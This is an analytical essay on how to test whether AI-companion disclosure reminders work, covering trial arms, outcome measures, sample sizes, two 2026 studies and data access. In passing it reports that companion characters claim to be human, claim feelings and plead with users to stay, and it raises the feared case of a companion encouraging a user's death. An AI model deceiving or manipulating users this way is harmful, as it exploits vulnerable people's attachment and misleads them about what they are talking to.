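### Medicine labels and mortgage forms

Other agencies have tested disclosures for years. For a medicine sold without a prescription in the United States, the label has to provide some of the guidance a doctor would otherwise give. In guidance from 2010, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends showing a draft label to a range of people, including some who read poorly, and asking them what to do in invented situations. For a painkiller, a question might describe a man with a stomach ulcer and ask whether he should take the drug. The company sets a target score in advance, which should be higher where a mistake would be more dangerous.

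Companies often then run a self-selection study, in which people decide whether the medicine suits them, and an actual-use trial, in which they take it home and use it unsupervised. In an actual-use trial of Opill, a contraceptive pill that the FDA approved for sale without a prescription in 2023, about 30 percent of participants reported taking more pills than they had received. The FDA's reviewers therefore doubted how far they could trust the participants' diaries.

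The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tested its new mortgage forms on 858 people in 20 places before requiring lenders to use them. People with the new forms answered questions about their loans 29 percent better than people with the old ones. Testing can also show that a seemingly sensible disclosure does harm. In 2004 James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo, economists at the Federal Trade Commission, tested a proposal to make mortgage brokers disclose their compensation. They showed loan offers to more than 500 recent mortgage customers, and those who saw the disclosure were more likely to choose the more expensive loan, because the disclosure drew their attention to the broker's fee and away from the total cost.

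A comprehension study of AI disclosures would cost little, and operators could run one before any other test. It could ask a question in the style of the FDA's, such as "Your companion writes that it is waiting for you at an address in New York. Who will open the door?" This would be a better question than "Is this an AI?", which nearly everyone answers correctly with or without a label. A regulator could set a very high target for correct answers, because someone who gets the question wrong could travel to meet the companion.

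But most attached users would pass any such test. To find out whether a disclosure affects their attachment or reliance, a regulator needs something more like an actual-use trial.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Some critics think disclosure laws fail so often that testing won't fix them. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), which covers disclosures ranging from mortgages to surgical consent forms, the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that people mostly don't read required disclosures, don't understand much of what they do read, and rarely use it when they decide. Shorter and simpler forms don't solve this, because the underlying choices are still complicated and every disclosure competes for attention with all the others. Legislators like disclosure anyway because it costs the state almost nothing and offends hardly anyone, and they feel less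 pressure to do something harder once they have passed such a law.

A one-sentence reminder isn't too long to read, but it still competes with other notices for users' attention. A teenager using a companion in California may see a notice that it is an AI, a warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, a message every three hours about taking a break, and a referral to a crisis line. The referral might save a life, but users who have learned to dismiss the other three may dismiss it too.

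A regulator would find it harder to judge whether disclosure crowds out stronger laws. New York's reminder requirement evidently didn't stop legislators from later restricting companion chatbots for minors. But it may have delayed them, and they haven't done the same for adults.

One reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, which the legal scholar Richard Craswell develops, is that some disclosures work even if few people read them, because they change what companies do. After Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in their windows, inspection scores rose, though researchers have since disputed whether fewer people fell ill. The grades gave restaurants a reason to improve, but an AI disclosure can't do this for chatbot operators, since they all show the same sentence however they behave. Publishing a figure that differs between companies, such as how often their characters claim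 to be human, might give them a reason to improve.

Disclosure could also make companies behave worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports an experiment on this. Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw only from a distance, with advice from people who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

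| What the adviser was paid for | Did the guesser know? | Average advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Not applicable | $16.48 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice too little, and they did worse than guessers who didn't know. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the expected discount and partly because the disclosure made them feel entitled to. An operator might similarly feel freer to let a character declare its love after warning users in a banner that nothing the character writes is true. Meta's internal rules allowed some false content if it came with a disclaimer, which suggests that companies do reason this way.

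The advisers in the experiment couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who had to disclose one were more likely to avoid it. A chatbot operator also has a choice, because it decides what its characters may claim. This suggests that a disclosure law would do more good if it made the company publish something embarrassing that it could fix.

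A trial that gives reminders to only some users couldn't detect this kind of licence, because the same company designs the character for both groups. A regulator would instead have to use test accounts on many services before and after a disclosure duty begins, and count how often the characters claim to be human.

### A trial inside the app

To learn what a reminder does to users, an operator would randomly assign accounts to different versions of its app. Assigning conversations instead would expose the same person to different versions, and someone who saw a reminder on Monday may still remember it on Tuesday. One such test has four groups, or arms, and everyone sees the same opening notice.

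| Arm | What is different |
|---|---|
| No reminder | Nothing after the opening notice |
| Timed reminder | New York's sentence after every three hours of use |
| Triggered reminder | A reminder when the companion claims to be human, or when the user seems to believe that it is |
| Design change | No reminder, but the companion doesn't claim to be human, claim to have feelings or plead with users to stay |

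In every arm, a user who sincerely asks whether the companion is real should get a truthful answer. This makes the arms a little more alike, but leaving someone deceived for a cleaner comparison would be indefensible.

The trial should analyse new and established users separately, because a disclosure could affect them differently. It might keep some new users from ever becoming attached, so the researchers would have to count everyone they assigned, including people who deleted the app on the first evening. Among established users, the trial would measure whether a reminder weakens an existing bond. The design change is the riskiest arm for established users. To avoid a repeat of the grief that followed Replika's update, the researchers should warn these users and change the companion gradually, or test this arm only on new users.

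Most people assigned to the timed reminder would never see one, because few conversations last three hours. If a tenth of the people in that arm saw one, and it lowered their reliance by 0.1 standard deviations, the arm's average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. A method from online advertising avoids this dilution. In the arm without reminders, the app records when it would have shown one but shows nothing, so researchers can compare people who saw the reminder with people who reached the same point and didn't. Colorado's draft defines a continuous interaction as one that persists through pauses and across several chats, so a timer that follows this definition would reach many more people than one that restarts with every session.

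The trial should run for months, because people get used to messages and an effect seen in the first week may be gone by the tenth.

### Five outcomes, five measures

A single score for "harm" would not show the regulator which effects a reminder had. A reminder could raise distress without changing attachment, or correct a few users' beliefs without changing anyone's habits.

| Outcome | Possible measure | What to watch for |
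|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Questions about invented situations, such as who will open the door | Nearly everyone may pass from the start |
| Belief about feelings | How likely the user thinks it is, from 0 to 100, that their own companion has feelings | Answers about "AI" in general may differ |
| Attachment | Ratings of closeness, and of how the user would feel if the companion disappeared | Users may be embarrassed to admit it |
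| Reliance | Hours and late-night use from the app's logs, and time spent with other people | Users may simply move to another app |
| Distress | A few questions shortly after a reminder and again a month later | Asking may itself upset people |

The questions in the comprehension row could affect the results, because asking users whether there is a person on the other end more or less discloses that the chatbot is an AI. The arm without reminders would get this disclosure too. The researchers could hide the question among others, or ask it of only a random part of each arm and check whether those people behave differently afterwards.

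Timing is the main problem in measuring a reminder's effect on distress. A user who reaches three hours of chatting at two in the morning is probably distressed whether or not a reminder appears. A fair test again compares users who saw the reminder with users who reached the same point and saw nothing.

### How many users it would take

As an illustration, suppose that 5 percent of an app's users believe they are talking to a person, that the reminder corrects half of them, and that being corrected lowers a user's reliance by 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than the label effect in most experiments. If the reminder has no effect on other users, average reliance falls by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.01 standard deviations.

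To compare the averages of two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each:

users per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 is for a two-sided 5 percent test, which would give a false positive one time in 20 if there were no real difference. The 0.84 gives 80 percent power, or a four in five chance of detecting a real effect of size d. With d = 0.01, the formula gives about 157,000 users per arm. For rare events, a term based on the event rates in the two arms replaces the 2 ÷ d² in the formula.

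| What the trial is looking for | Difference | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reliance on average, if only the corrected users change | 0.01 standard deviations | 157,000 |
| Lower reliance on average, if the reminder affects users generally | 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| Lower reliance among mistaken users alone | 0.2 standard deviations | 392 |
| More users showing signs of distress | From 1 to 1.5 per 100 | 7,700 |
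| More cases of a rare, serious harm | From 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 | 784,000 |

If Alex Bores is right that a reminder works on people who already know, and the effect is as large as 0.1 standard deviations, a medium-sized app could detect it. Comparing three arms with the one without reminders requires a stricter statistical test, so the trial would need about 2,100 users per arm, or roughly 17,000 people in total to cover both new and established users. Even with 1,570 users per arm, the margin of error would be about 0.07 standard deviations either way, so a result close to zero would rule out an effect of 0.1.

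If the reminder helps only mistaken users, it makes far more sense to find those users first. Under the same assumptions, the average effect among them is 0.2, so the trial needs 392 people per arm. Researchers would have to question about 7,800 people to fill each arm, a twentieth of the 157,000 needed without screening. They would have to ask the questions well before the trial, because the questions might correct people's beliefs.

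The bottom row is discouraging because the worst harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear from reminders, encouraging a user to join the companion in death, would be very rare if it happens at all. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of cases in an arm of 2,000 users is 0.2. So a trial of any realistic size can't show that reminders are safe in this respect, and a rule to stop the trial only after a death would be useless.

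The stopping rule should depend on something more common, such as distress scores or the number of users who mention self-harm. An independent board could check these at set intervals and close an arm if its users were clearly worse off than those without reminders. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. With five checks at the ordinary 5 percent level, there is about a 14 percent chance of seeing a "significant" difference when none exists. Medical trials usually correct for this by using a stricter threshold at each check. For a reminder it might be better to accept some false alarms, since losing data by closing an arm by mistake is less serious than hurting people by closing it late. The board should also look separately at users who were lonely or in distress at the start, because an average over thousands of contented users could easily hide harm to them.

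### What happened when researchers followed real users

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439, or 37 percent, answered. They estimated that the odds of answering again fell by 37 percent for each extra standard deviation in how intensively people had used the chatbots at the start, and by 27 percent for each extra standard deviation of well-being. The follow-up therefore underrepresented the happiest users and the heaviest users, who worry legislators most.

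The team had recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid volunteers for research, and 59.5 percent of the original participants were no longer active there. They made up about 704 of the 743 people missing from the follow-up, so few of those the researchers could still reach failed to answer. A trial inside the app wouldn't depend on a recruitment site, and the logs would record when each person stopped using the companion, even if they never filled in another survey.

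Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results for the people they lost, but this can't fully correct for unmeasured differences. Their first survey made people choose one main reason for using the chatbot, and the second let them rate several, so the answers aren't directly comparable. They also couldn't tell whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation during the year. In a randomised trial, an update would reach every arm at once, so it would be much less of a problem if the operator told the researchers about it.

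The survey found that people who still used chatbots heavily after a year spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. Without random assignment, it can't show which caused which.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning 306 to two weeks and 319 to a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant sites and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations to detect use on their phone. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw others in person more often, but their general well-being didn't clearly change.

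Companion users might respond more strongly to a break than these participants, most of whom used ChatGPT for work and not for company. But if two weeks without any AI assistant lowers loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, a reminder that people can dismiss in a second probably does less. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which takes 1,570 users per arm to detect, then looks optimistic.

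Zhao and colleagues had planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3. With the 500 people who finished, a simple comparison of the two groups would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. They improved that chance by surveying people several times and measuring each person's change from their own starting point, and a trial of reminders should do the same. But when a small study finds a small effect, the estimate is often too high, because a lower one would not have been statistically significant.

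The two groups also finished at different rates, 86 percent in the two-week group and 74 percent among those who had given up AI for a day, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second less than $6. If the people who left were lonelier or less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison is biased. This problem would be worse in a trial of reminders if the reminders themselves drove people away.

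The best argument for using logs comes from the follow-up two weeks later. People who had given up AI for two weeks reported spending less time on it than the others, by 0.43 standard deviations, but the ChatGPT logs that 326 participants shared showed no clear difference. The logs cover fewer people and vary a lot, so they don't prove that the self-reports were wrong. Still, a regulator who relied on surveys alone might have wrongly concluded that the break had a lasting effect on people's habits.

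### Who holds the data and who runs the trial

Only operators can randomise their users and see the logs, and they have reasons not to run a trial. If a trial showed that reminders don't work, the operator would have evidence that its legal safeguard doesn't protect users. If it showed that the companion's behaviour increases dependence, lawyers for injured users would ask for the results. So few companies are likely to volunteer, and a trial that a company designs and analyses alone wouldn't persuade many people.

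The FDA's arrangement is a reasonable model. The company pays for and runs the study, while the agency comments on the plan beforehand and examines the data afterwards. For companion chatbots, a university team could publicly register the plan, choose the outcomes and analyze the data. The operator would supply which group each account was assigned to, the times of reminders, the minutes of use and the number of crisis referrals, so nobody outside the company would need to read a conversation.

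Even modest access has been contested in recent California bills. A June 2026 version of SB 1119, published by CalMatters, required independent child-safety audits and let the attorney general obtain the reports, but kept them confidential. A version of AB 2023 would have had the attorney general set up a process for researchers to get access, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Amendments to that bill removed a power to share audit reports with independent child-safety groups, and an industry coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the removal. Companies have some legitimate worries about trade secrets and privacy, but a table of averages for each test group wouldn't raise either concern much.

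Users in a trial of reminders should agree to take part. In 2014 Facebook disclosed that it had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether their moods changed, and many people were angry that it hadn't asked users' permission. But a consent form that explained the whole purpose of the trial would itself remind users that the companion is an AI. If an ethics board agreed that this was fair, the researchers could tell users that the app is testing different messages and features, and explain the rest afterwards. The people who sign up will still differ from those who don't, but far fewer attached users would refuse an occasional message than would refuse to give up their companion for two weeks.

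The first trial should probably exclude minors, although several of the laws exist mainly for them. Minors can't consent for themselves, and states are already changing what companion chatbots may do with them. Results from adults might not apply to minors.

The law also limits whether a trial can include a group that gets no reminders. In New York, withholding the three-hour reminder from a companion user would violate article 47, so a trial there could only compare the legal minimum with something more, such as different wording or a question about human contact. California's 2025 law requires no periodic reminder for adults, so an operator there could compare a reminder with none. It would first have to check the final text of SB 1119, because LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists that bill as amending the section that contains the notices. A legislature that wanted to know how reminders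 affect users in its own state could allow a supervised exception for research, or phase in a new requirement by lottery, giving half of an operator's accounts the reminder six months before the rest.
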